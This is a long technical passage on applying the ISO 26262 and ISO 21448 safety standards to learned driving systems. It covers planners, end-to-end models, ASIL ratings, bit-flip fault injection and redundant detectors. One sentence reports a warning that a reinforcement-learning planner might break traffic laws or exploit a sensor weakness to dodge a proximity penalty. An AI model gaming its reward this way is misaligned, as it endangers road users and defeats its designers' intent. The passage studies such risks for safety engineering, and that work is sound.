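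A recall in May 2025 leaves a similar question open. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 270 vehicles after an empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April. The stated cause was an inaccurate prediction of the other car's movement. The car had come out of a driveway and stopped, but the robotaxi's software had predicted that it would continue. That explanation does not establish whether the predictor was a trained model, hand-written rules or a mixture, or whether the error came from a bug, a gap in the data or the difficulty of the task.

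Prediction is also harder to judge than detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a prediction has no ground truth when it is made, since a good predictor should reflect the range of possible futures. Expecting the car to continue was not necessarily an error, but ruling out the possibility that it would stop would have been. US recall law did not require Zoox to make these distinctions, because the law defines defects to include those in performance as well as in construction or components. Zoox corrected the behaviour with a software update, as it would have done for a programming mistake.

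## Learned planning and end-to-end driving models

A detector describes what is on the road, and a planner chooses what the car should do. Engineers can compare a detector's bounding boxes with the pedestrians who were there. They have no such reference for a planner, because several manoeuvres may be acceptable in the same situation, and the ones the car did not choose never happen.

A manoeuvre has no true value, so a planner is in error under ISO 26262 only if it departs from its specification. If programmers wrote the planner, the company has requirements to compare it with. ISO 21448:2022 uses the term driving policy for the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions", so more than one action can be acceptable. If engineers trained the planner on recordings of human drivers, the recordings take the place of written rules.

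Recordings of human driving are a poor substitute for rules. Suppose a box is lying in the lane, and half of the recorded drivers steered two metres to the left of it and half two metres to the right. A planner that goes left has done nothing wrong, but it is four metres away from half of the examples, so its average squared distance from all of them is 8. A planner that drives straight into the box is two metres away from every example and gets a better score of 4, since lower is better. Developers can avoid this problem by training a planner to propose several separate trajectories, but distance from the demonstrations still cannot define a malfunction.

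The recordings may also contain driving habits that the company does not want. If most of the drivers followed the car ahead at a gap of one second, a planner that does the same has learned the behavior in its training data. The functional safety team would find no departure from the design intent, and the SOTIF team would have to judge whether one second is acceptable.

Some planners instead learn by trial and error in simulation, from a reward for good driving. Salay and colleagues warn that such a planner might break traffic laws to arrive sooner, or avoid the penalty for driving too close to other cars by exploiting a sensor weakness that hides how close they are. They attribute this behaviour to faults in the reward function and so place it under ISO 26262. However, the Introduction to ISO 21448:2022 lists unexpected behaviour of decision-making algorithms among the hazards that remain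 when a system is free of the faults ISO 26262 covers. Which standard applies is therefore as unclear as it was for wrong labels, and there is no labelling policy to consult.

Planners also have to be tested differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls for closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to the car, because replayed traffic cannot react to a planner's decisions. Topan, Anand and colleagues make the same distinction in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. They consider replay sufficient and orders of magnitude cheaper for counting false emergency braking, but consider a closed loop necessary for collisions at intersections. Evidence about a planner therefore also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

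### Separate tests for sensing, planning and acting

Subclause 4.2.3 of ISO 21448 sets out a sense-plan-act model. Sensing turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning uses that description to choose a manoeuvre, and acting carries out the manoeuvre with the steering and brakes. The later clauses follow this division. Clause 7 treats the insufficiencies of planning algorithms separately from those of sensors and actuators. Clause 10, on known scenarios, has separate subclauses for verifying sensing, the planning algorithm, actuation and the integrated system. To test the three elements separately, engineers need interfaces where they can read the output of one element and control the input of the next.

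An end-to-end model removes most of those interfaces. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types. A monolithic model uses a single network to turn sensor data into control commands. A modular end-to-end model keeps sub-modules with explicit interfaces, but developers train them together.

In ISO's terms, a monolithic network is one element whose only output is the trajectory or command. An unsuitable output is then almost equivalent to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. ISO calls an insufficiency "single-point" if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, so nearly every insufficiency in a monolithic network is single-point unless something downstream corrects the trajectory.

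ISO 26262 ratings are also hard to assign to separate parts of an end-to-end model. Engineers can allocate a safety requirement to the relevant module in a modular stack, but the same weights in a single network may affect both emergency braking and the smoothness of a lane change. The whole network therefore takes the highest ASIL of any safety goal that depends on its output.

### A cut-in on a motorway

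Suppose a car with an automated motorway function is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A slower car, at 20 m/s, moves over from the next lane 25 metres ahead and keeps its speed. The gap closes at 10 m/s. If the automated car brakes at once, a deceleration of 10² / (2 × 25) = 2 m/s² is just enough to avoid contact, and any delay increases it:

| Delay before braking | Remaining gap | Deceleration needed |
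|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 10 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 5 m | 10.0 m/s² |

Braking immediately at 3 m/s² or changing into the next lane if it is free would be acceptable. Braking at 8 m/s² would avoid a collision in front but might cause one behind.

In a modular stack, a detector tracks the other car, a predictor estimates whether it will cut in, a planner chooses a trajectory, and a controller applies the brakes. The team might allow one second for the whole sequence: 0.3 seconds for detection, 0.4 for prediction, 0.1 for planning and 0.2 for the brakes to respond. Each figure is a requirement that engineers can test separately. If the car takes 1.5 seconds in a test, engineers may find from the log that the detector reported the other car after 0.2 seconds but the predictor took one second to recognise the cut-in.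 The late prediction is the output insufficiency. The triggering condition might be that the other driver did not signal, in which case the team can add cut-ins without signals to the training data.

An end-to-end model may also brake after 1.5 seconds, but the log contains only camera frames and trajectories. The network may respond poorly to cars of that shape, or the drivers in its training data may have reacted late. These explanations call for different remedies, and the team cannot tell them apart with a single test. It can still render the scene again in a simulator with the indicator on. If the car then brakes earlier, the team knows that the missing signal is a triggering condition, even if it doesn't know which part of the network is weak.

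The two designs allow different evidence under each standard:

| Evidence | Modular stack | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262: requirements and ASILs | For each module, e.g. prediction within 0.4 s | For the network as a whole, e.g. braking within 1 s |
| ISO 26262: software | Reviews, unit tests and coverage of programmed modules; tests of every interface | The same for the code that runs the network; tests of its input and output formats |
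| ISO 26262: hardware | Effect of a fault on each module's output | Effect of a fault on the trajectory |
| ISO 21448: sensing | Measured errors in the other car's position and speed | Quality of the camera images |
| ISO 21448: planning | Response to thousands of cut-ins, supplied as exact positions and speeds | Response to cut-ins rendered as images, with perception errors mixed in |
| ISO 21448: actuation | Requested against delivered deceleration | The same |
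| ISO 21448: integrated system | Track tests, closed-loop simulation, endurance runs | The same |

With an end-to-end model, developers keep evidence about the whole car but lose evidence about its parts, so they need much more test data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which comes from the development of BMW's first level 3 system, gives an example with invented figures. Three sensors of different kinds look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A Bayesian estimate puts their miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A team that tested the combined system as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred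 times as much data. A network that merges the three sensors internally produces no separate detections to count, so its developers would need the larger number.

### Practice since the 2017 recommendation

Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end machine learning, mainly because the standard presupposes a stable hierarchy of components. They added that end-to-end training can sometimes require exponentially more data, and warned that a single component can cause the same problems if it becomes too large. When they assessed the standard's techniques, they assumed that engineers would train individual components and program the architecture connecting them.

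Several companies have since adopted end-to-end models. Wayve trains one model for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular approach had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". He is describing the difficulty of writing a driving policy, and a company that stops writing one for that reason also gives up the specification that ISO 26262 takes as its reference.

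Even Waymo, which rejects pure end-to-end designs, has moved away from small components. It describes its earlier specialised modules as unmaintainable at scale and now prefers fewer, larger models. Its head of onboard software told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. Still, the disagreement is now about what to put around a large model, and hardly anyone in it defends the small trained units that Salay and colleagues had in mind.

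### Safety arguments for end-to-end models

Research on how to argue that such models are safe mostly works around the missing structure. Kou and colleagues use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a control loop and looks for commands that are missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. They extend it from the moving car to five stages of development and use, starting with the choice of training scenes. They apply it to a level 3 motorway function with six system-level hazards, including failure to keep a safe distance from other road users. In the cut-in example, this analysis could show that the team left ramp merges out of the training scenes. But Kou and colleagues consider only modular end-to-end models, whose perception, navigation and planning modules they can analyse one by one. The analysis also identifies possible causes but does not measure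 how often they lead to danger.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) start from the hazard analysis of ISO 26262. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and text, such as a passenger's instruction, and produces driving actions and an explanation in words. Taking instructions creates a new source of hazards, because a passenger may tell the car to overtake or reverse when that is dangerous. The researchers list five functions of a model called SimLingo and nine situations, including lane changes and overtaking, and examine what happens in each situation if a function malfunctions. From the results they build two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

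Their work shows that a HARA is possible without any internal interfaces, because it deals with behaviour at vehicle level. Classifying failures afterwards is harder. One of the five functions is rejecting dangerous instructions, and SimLingo could fail to do this even if its hardware and code worked correctly. Calling that a malfunction stretches the term to cover what would be an insufficiency under ISO 21448. The safety case also applies only to SimLingo in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

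Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, obtain a mathematical guarantee instead, for small networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. The networks drive at 8.94 m/s (20 mph) in CARLA on two roads and have between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. The requirement is that the car stays in its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. A constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways by

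y = v²T² Δδ / (2L)

where v is the speed, L the wheelbase and T the time for which the error persists. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to simulated drives on one of the roads. The resulting limit on the steering error is 1.2% of the maximum steering angle of 70°, or about 0.84°.

They then render each camera position twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or with low sun, and blend the two images in every proportion from 0 to 1. Bound propagation passes this whole range through the network and calculates limits that the steering command cannot exceed. On one road this covers 133 camera positions in minutes, whereas testing ten strengths of fog at each position would give 10¹³³ combinations. The calculation identified conditions in which the networks trained only on clear images failed. It also showed that a network can pass checks on clear images and full-strength fog even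 though its worst case lies in between.

This partly answers the objection that learned planners have no specification, since "stay in the lane" is a written limit and the proof applies to the finished weights. But the method depends heavily on the images. A physical formula for fog reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so Ghalan and colleagues abandoned the formula. They also had to leave out rain, which the simulator renders with a random element. A blend of two images cannot represent a cut-in, because the other car moves and the right response depends on its speed.

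The method is also better suited to small networks, because it needs more computation as networks grow. By comparison, Alpamayo 1, a VLA model from the chip company NVIDIA, has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* reports that developers can adapt the model into smaller ones for use in vehicles. Even allowing for this, and for the fact that parameters and neurons are different counts, the difference in scale is very large.

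NVIDIA's safety method relies mainly on statistics. In one example target from Topan and colleagues, a supervised driving function at intersections may have at most one conflict in 20,000 hours that people could not generally control. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence, a team needs about 60,000 hours of driving without such a conflict. It can then select the intersections from that driving for simulation. This method works for any architecture because it concerns the car's behaviour. Another example target, for level 4, allows one camera error relevant to lane changes per 10,000 hours. To measure that, engineers need a perception output they can inspect, which a monolithic network does not have.

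### Putting structure back

Developers who use large driving models often argue that they can restore the missing structure with intermediate outputs, explicit rules or a second, conventional system.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the approach with intermediate outputs. Waymo trains its model end to end, and the components exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers without fixed meanings. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout, which other software can use to check a trajectory while the car is driving. In the cut-in example, engineers could set a requirement for the model to report the other car in time, and could check whether it had done so to help locate a failure. But the planner also receives the embeddings, so a correct object list does not guarantee that the trajectory takes those objects into account.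 The list therefore does not bound the planner's behaviour as an interface in a modular stack would.

Explanations in words have a similar weakness. NVIDIA offers the reasoning traces of its Alpamayo 2 Super model as a way to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. But a trace may mention a merging car while the trajectory continues at full speed. The 2026 paper *Drive the Thoughts* is about monitoring the consistency between reasoning and trajectory during driving.

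Explicit rules are easier to specify. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known set, defines safe distances and requires a response, such as braking, when the car is closer than that. Such a rule could, for example, require enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², assuming the automated car reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². At the speeds in the cut-in example, the automated car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop and the other car needs 25, so the minimum gap is 65 metres. The actual gap is 25 metres, so the cut-in breaks the rule as soon as the other car moves over. A safety layer that always responds by braking at 6 m/s² endangers the car behind when 2 or 3 m/s² would have been enough. If the rule instead assumes that the other car keeps its speed, about 13 metres are enough and the layer does nothing. Choosing the rule, like choosing the limit on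 braking force, is SOTIF work, even though ISO 26262 covers the software that applies it.

Rules about distances and speeds are also not designed to catch semantic errors, such as a VLA model misinterpreting a direction or hallucinating part of a scene (*Causal Scene Narration*, 2026). Monitors that check for these errors need more time, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the delay can cause the collision the monitor should prevent. In the cut-in example, adding half a second of analysis to a one-second delay raises the necessary deceleration from 3.3 to 5 m/s².

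Waymo has a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and considers it non-negotiable at level 4. The limits give engineers definite criteria to test against. But Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, using techniques such as reinforcement learning, so parts of it may raise the same questions as the planner. According to the 2025 post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the decoder misses a car cutting in, the error could affect both the trajectory and the check.

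NVIDIA describes a design that combines two complete stacks, a "safety-certified" perception and planning stack and an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo. The design is already in a production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, outside assessors found that the operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ISO 26262 at ASIL D, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Neither result shows that the learned model chooses good manoeuvres, so the safety argument depends on the conventional stack and on the mechanism that decides when that stack should override the model.

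*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a smaller version of this idea, in which a simple monitor with a formal specification checks a complex AI component and can bring the car to a verified safe state. Dividing an ASIL between the monitor and the AI component requires them to be sufficiently independent. A safe state is also hard to define on a motorway, because stopping in the lane after a cut-in may be more dangerous than continuing.

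How much a conventional layer can achieve depends mainly on whether someone is watching the road. For lane keeping at level 2, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a limit on steering force, developed to ASIL D, that prevents violent swerves without complex perception. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so an acceptable rate for them might be one failure in 1,000 hours, which a company can demonstrate in road tests. Engineers can put the same limit around an end-to-end model without knowing its weights. From level 3 upwards, nobody is ready to correct the gentler errors immediately. A layer that protects the car from a cut-in has to detect the other car, predict its path and choose between braking and changing lane. Programmers can write the rules for that choice, but the layer still needs perception to apply them. If it uses a trained detector,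 engineers again face the problem of specifying what the detector should recognise.

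## Integrity ratings, hardware faults and redundant channels

A safety layer, a monitor or a second detector lowers the risk only if engineers build it carefully enough. Under ISO 26262, the ASIL determines how carefully they must work and how often the hardware may fail. A SOTIF argument therefore relies on high enough ratings for the parts it depends on and on a sound analysis of their hardware, both of which are harder to achieve with trained networks.

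### A QM rating for hands-off driving

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, examines a level 2 function that steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The function is only for certain roads, such as motorways, and a perception module detects whether the car is on one. In the example, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The module wrongly places the car on the motorway, the system offers to steer, and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong trajectory, and the car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object.

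In the HARA, Abbaspour and colleagues rate unintended activation of this function S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM and therefore no further safety requirements under ISO 26262. They add that it is not safety relevant, because the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is meant to work. Their SOTIF analysis again uses severity 2 and controllability 2, but has no exposure class. They read ISO 21448 as requiring an assessment of the remaining risk when both values are above zero, as they are here.

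The QM rating depends on the choice of E2. With S2 and C2, the result is QM at E1 or E2, ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. The paper does not explain why it uses E2. Roads that resemble motorways may be rare for the average driver, but E3 could be more accurate in a region with many of them. Changing C2 to C3 at E2 would also give ASIL A. A driver who has let go of the wheel and trusts the system's judgement of the road may react late. NHTSA's analysts rated lane drift higher for the same reason. The remark about the driver's responsibility does not justify a lower rating, because C2 already accounts for what drivers can do.

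The example shows that a QM rating does not rule out a SOTIF hazard. This follows from the definitions, because a low exposure class can reduce a rating to QM without making the crash any less severe. As Abbaspour and colleagues point out, S1 with C1 gives QM at every exposure. (They extend this to hazards in which only one of the two values is 1, but the ASIL table does not support that, since S1 with C3 gives ASIL A at E3.)

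Abbaspour and colleagues assume "for the purposes of this discussion" that the risk in this example exceeds the acceptance criterion. They give no data on how often a real module confuses two roads, and an actual assessment might find the risk acceptable.

They then derive requirements for the module. It must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If every score counts as a classification, the module makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, so the limit of one error is far stricter. At 100 km/h, that limit amounts to one error per 1,000 km. Their example of a SOTIF target is one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. To meet it, drivers and other safety measures would have to prevent such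 an event after 999 of every 1,000 false classifications. The paper gives no evidence that they would.

The QM rating also affects the assumption about faults. Abbaspour and colleagues write that many parts supporting such modules, including accelerators and data pipelines, are rated QM. A hardware fault that makes the module report a motorway can cause the same crash as a network that confuses the roads. ISO 26262 then covers the fault only formally, as with the QM-rated hand sensor in the lane keeping example. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend a full SOTIF assessment of every AI perception component, and ISO/PAS 8800 where the assessment finds hazards, even if the ISO 26262 rating stays the same. That would improve the work on the network's insufficiencies, but the accelerator would still have no failure-rate target.

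### Failure-rate targets and diagnostic coverage

For parts with a higher ASIL, Part 5 of ISO 26262 limits how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal. ISO (2018) offers two methods for showing that the limit is met, an overall probabilistic metric and a separate evaluation of each cause. The overall metric is measured in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the targets in the second column of the table below. The third column comes from an online guide, *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, and concerns latent faults, which stay unnoticed until another fault makes them dangerous. For example, a failed watchdog is a latent fault because its failure goes unnoticed until the chip locks up.

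| ASIL | Maximum failure rate | Minimum latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10 FIT | 90% |
| C | 100 FIT | 80% |
| B | 100 FIT | 60% |
| A | No target | No target |

Ten FIT is one failure in 100 million hours. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, that is about three failures a year across the fleet.

Few complex chips are this reliable without help, so engineers add safety mechanisms. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that these mechanisms detect or control. If the accelerator chip has a total rate of 500 FIT for faults that could stop the car from braking for pedestrians, 90% coverage leaves 50 FIT, which is low enough for ASIL B or C. ASIL D requires more than 98% coverage, because 98% would leave 10 FIT, the limit for all the hardware combined. If a control unit accounts for 3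 FIT, as in an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262*, 7 FIT remain for all other components.

Part 5 also has a single-point fault metric, which measures how well the architecture copes with individual faults. *ACCESS* (2024) gives the formula:

SPFM = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ

Here λ is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. λ_SPF is the rate of faults that violate a safety goal on their own and have no safety mechanism, and λ_RF is the rate of faults that an existing mechanism fails to catch. If λ is 500 FIT and λ_SPF + λ_RF is 50 FIT, the metric is 90%.

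To use these formulas, engineers have to decide which faults are dangerous. This is easy when a chip locks up, because the boxes stop arriving, but harder when it keeps producing boxes from slightly wrong numbers.

### One flipped bit in a weight

A common number format for weights has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. The value is ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127). For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126. The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position:

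| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, far less than the rounding that engineers accept when they quantise a network. Flipping the highest exponent bit can make the weight so large that it dominates the rest of the calculation. An experiment cited in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) found that a single flip in the most significant bits of the weights could make a network's output nearly random. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit reduces the weight almost to zero, and the effect depends on how much the network relied on that weight.

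Quantisation limits the damage a bit flip can do. If an 8-bit weight counts steps of 0.01, then 0.5 is stored as 50. The worst flip is in the sign bit, which turns 50 into −78 and the weight into −0.78. The error is serious for one weight, but many other weights of similar size contribute to the same result.

### Fault injection in networks and accelerators

Nobody can derive the effect of every bit flip on paper, so researchers inject faults and observe what happens. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) did this with openpilot, an open-source level 2 system, driving in the CARLA simulator. Each fault flipped two bits in the weights. There are more than 53 billion possible pairs, so Zhao and colleagues searched the 100 most influential weights for the bits that most distorted the planned path. In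 some runs, they also waited to inject the fault until the car was close to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of its lane.

| Bits | Timing | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Searched | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched | Chosen moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

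The harmful flips were mostly in exponent and sign bits. On a newer version of openpilot with 16-bit weights, bit flips selected by search and injected at a chosen moment still caused unsafe following distances in 35% of runs and lane departures in 50%.

These figures do not show how often natural faults are dangerous. The search selects the worst bits, which cosmic radiation does not do. The random faults are not representative either, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits and left out the exponent bits. The choice of double flips also matters, because the usual error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit per memory word but can only detect two. If the car then reloaded the weights, the corruption would not persist from frame to frame, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' study.

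Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) come closer to a natural rate for faults inside the accelerator in *ENFOR-SA*. They simulated the registers of a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply and add numbers and pass them to their neighbours. They injected nearly 42 million random bit flips while ten image classifiers with 8-bit weights ran. A fault counted as critical if it changed the classifier's top-ranked label.

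On average, 0.55% of faults were critical, from 0.11% for the largest network to 1.00% for the smallest. The array masks many faults, for instance when it multiplies a corrupted weight by zero. When Tonetto and colleagues flipped bits directly in the software variables, which skips this masking, an average of 2.98% were critical. The array can also spread a fault. A flipped control bit in one unit can corrupt the whole column below it, so units in the upper rows are more critical.

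An earlier study compared an accelerator directly with the automotive targets. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, injected more than two million faults for each of three networks, two for images and one for speech. They allowed the accelerator a share of the whole chip's 10 FIT in proportion to its area. For the smallest version, with 12% of the area, that is 1.2 FIT, or about 10⁻¹⁶ failures per calculation of 0.3 milliseconds. (The printed text gives 0.12 FIT, but the limit per calculation corresponds to 1.2.)

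All four versions met the target for ASIL B and C but not the one for ASIL D. Duplicating the entire accelerator would double its area. Tyagi and colleagues instead duplicated the two most sensitive blocks, which manage data flow and decode the weights, and hardened the storage cells in two others. This met the ASIL D target with 38% more area. The calculation assumes that error correction or parity checks already protect the memory, and it covers only brief disturbances such as those from radiation.

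Permanent defects, such as those from wear, need separate treatment. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of graphics processors, explains that engineers cannot model a permanent fault in the logic as a simple bit flip in memory, because its effect persists. The calculation may hang, finish correctly, trigger an error report or finish with a wrong result that nobody notices. A watchdog catches a hang, but a checksum over the stored weights does not catch an unnoticed wrong result, because the weights are intact.

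### When the hardware analysis needs SOTIF evidence

Both accelerator studies treat a fault as harmless if the network still gives the same answer, so their failure rates depend partly on the network. Tyagi and colleagues found that the rate on the same hardware varied significantly between networks and was always highest for the speech network. As a rough illustration using Tonetto's percentages, if radiation flips bits in an accelerator's registers at a rate of 1,000 FIT, 1.1 FIT are critical with the most tolerant of the ten networks, well below the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. With the least tolerant network, 10 FIT are critical, which uses up the entire limit.

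For a pedestrian detector, what matters is how far a pedestrian's confidence score lies above the threshold. Call this distance the margin, m. If a fault occurs at rate λ and lowers every score by δ, the rate at which it becomes dangerous for a given pedestrian is roughly

λ × P(m < δ)

where P is the share of otherwise detected pedestrians whose margin is smaller than δ. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a fault lowers scores by 0.05. In clear daylight, perhaps 1% of the detected pedestrians score between 0.5 and 0.55. In low sun, it might be 20%. The same corrupted weight in the same chip is then twenty times as dangerous in low sun.

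Only tests on representative images can provide these percentages, and those tests are SOTIF work. This reverses the dependence in the Introduction to ISO 21448, because functional safety engineers need SOTIF evidence to decide which hardware faults are dangerous. If the test images contain too few low-sun scenes, the SOTIF team will overestimate the detector's performance and the hardware team will underestimate the chip's failure rate.

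The analysis can also become outdated without any change to the hardware. If the SOTIF team raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 to reduce false alarms, every margin shrinks by 0.1. More hardware faults then cause missed pedestrians, and someone has to repeat the calculation, as they do after retraining.

The danger of a hardware fault also depends on how long it lasts. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes faults in stored weights from faults in temporary results. A flipped bit in a temporary result usually affects one frame, which a car can often make up for, but a flipped weight affects every frame until the system reloads it. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example of a stationary vehicle ahead, a crash became possible after nearly two seconds without braking. Using a checksum to compare the weights with the original file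 every second could catch the flip in time to prevent such a crash, if the car can reload the weights quickly.

Such checks can avoid the reversed dependence. The functional safety team can treat every wrong number as dangerous, regardless of its effect on the network's output, and use checksums, self-tests and duplicated calculations to find it. None of these requires knowledge of pedestrians or low sun. But catching every wrong number takes more chip area. Tyagi and colleagues saved area by not duplicating the whole accelerator, but part of that saving depends on the network tolerating some faults, and they showed this tolerance only for the networks they tested.

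Engineers can also test faults and difficult scenes together. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench with real computing hardware that can delay sensor data, shift a sensor's recorded position and flip bits in the processors of the same driving system. A team could use such a bench to flip a bit in a weight while the simulated sun is low. That would address the combined risk (the term J in the sum of risks), which neither standard clearly assigns to one team.

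### Splitting an ASIL between two channels

Running the same calculation on two chips and comparing the results reveals a fault in one of them. It does not reveal that the detector has missed a pedestrian in low sun, because both copies use the same weights and miss the same person. To catch that error, the car needs a second detector that works differently.

ISO 26262 gives companies a reason to build redundant channels. Under ASIL decomposition, a team may develop two redundant elements at lower ASILs if each can fulfil the safety requirement and they are sufficiently independent. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) explains that two ASIL B components can together meet an ASIL D requirement, and that an ASIL A component with an ASIL B component can meet ASIL C. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), decomposition is the only known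 way to reduce a learned component's ASIL after the HARA. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 also encouraged redundancy directly, and a table reproduced by Salay and Czarnecki lists independent parallel redundancy as recommended at ASIL C and highly recommended at ASIL D.

Decomposition is attractive for neural networks because many software methods that Part 6 prescribes at high ASILs do not work for trained weights. *Safety design concepts* goes further and suggests treating a wrong output of three or more redundant networks as a "safe fault". In ISO 26262, safe faults include combinations of three or more independent hardware faults, which need no safety measures. The proposal depends on the networks failing independently, so the paper recommends a different model, training data and team for each. The rule is plausible for hardware because three unrelated parts rarely break at the same time,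 but glare makes detection harder for all three networks at once.

Microchip defines dependent failures as failures whose probability of occurring together is not the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either of them detects someone. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the second detector also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the first one misses, this happens once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

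Two detectors can share this many misses without having any part in common, because the same scenes can be difficult for both. Suppose 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun, each detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in those encounters, and neither misses anyone otherwise. Each then misses one in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in low sun are independent, they both miss the same pedestrian in 10% × 10% = 1% of low-sun encounters, which is one in 10,000 overall.

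Engineers who check for independence under ISO 26262 might look for a shared power supply, clock or software library. Two detectors could pass this check and still both miss a person in low sun, because a detector can miss someone while working as designed, without a fault. Engineers can therefore learn little from an ISO 26262-compliant decomposition about how often both detectors will miss someone, and must get that evidence from SOTIF tests.

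### Measured correlation between errors

Conventional software had a similar problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating. The versions' failures were strongly correlated, with simultaneous failures significantly more common than independence would predict. Bishop later identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important source of shared faults. Two detectors can similarly share faults through a common labelling policy or data plan. For example, separate teams and network designs will not compensate for data sets that both omit wheelchair users.

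Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small neural networks to classify handwritten letters and photographs of animals and machines. Within each pair, they varied the training images, the network design and the method for setting the initial weights. They calculated the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail together.

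| Training images of the two networks | Handwritten letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the network design or the initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation between the networks' errors. Using different training images reduced it, but those networks were also less accurate. When two letter classifiers differed in all three, each was wrong about 10% of the time. Both would be wrong on about 1.1% of letters if their errors were independent, but with the measured correlation the figure is about 6.5%.

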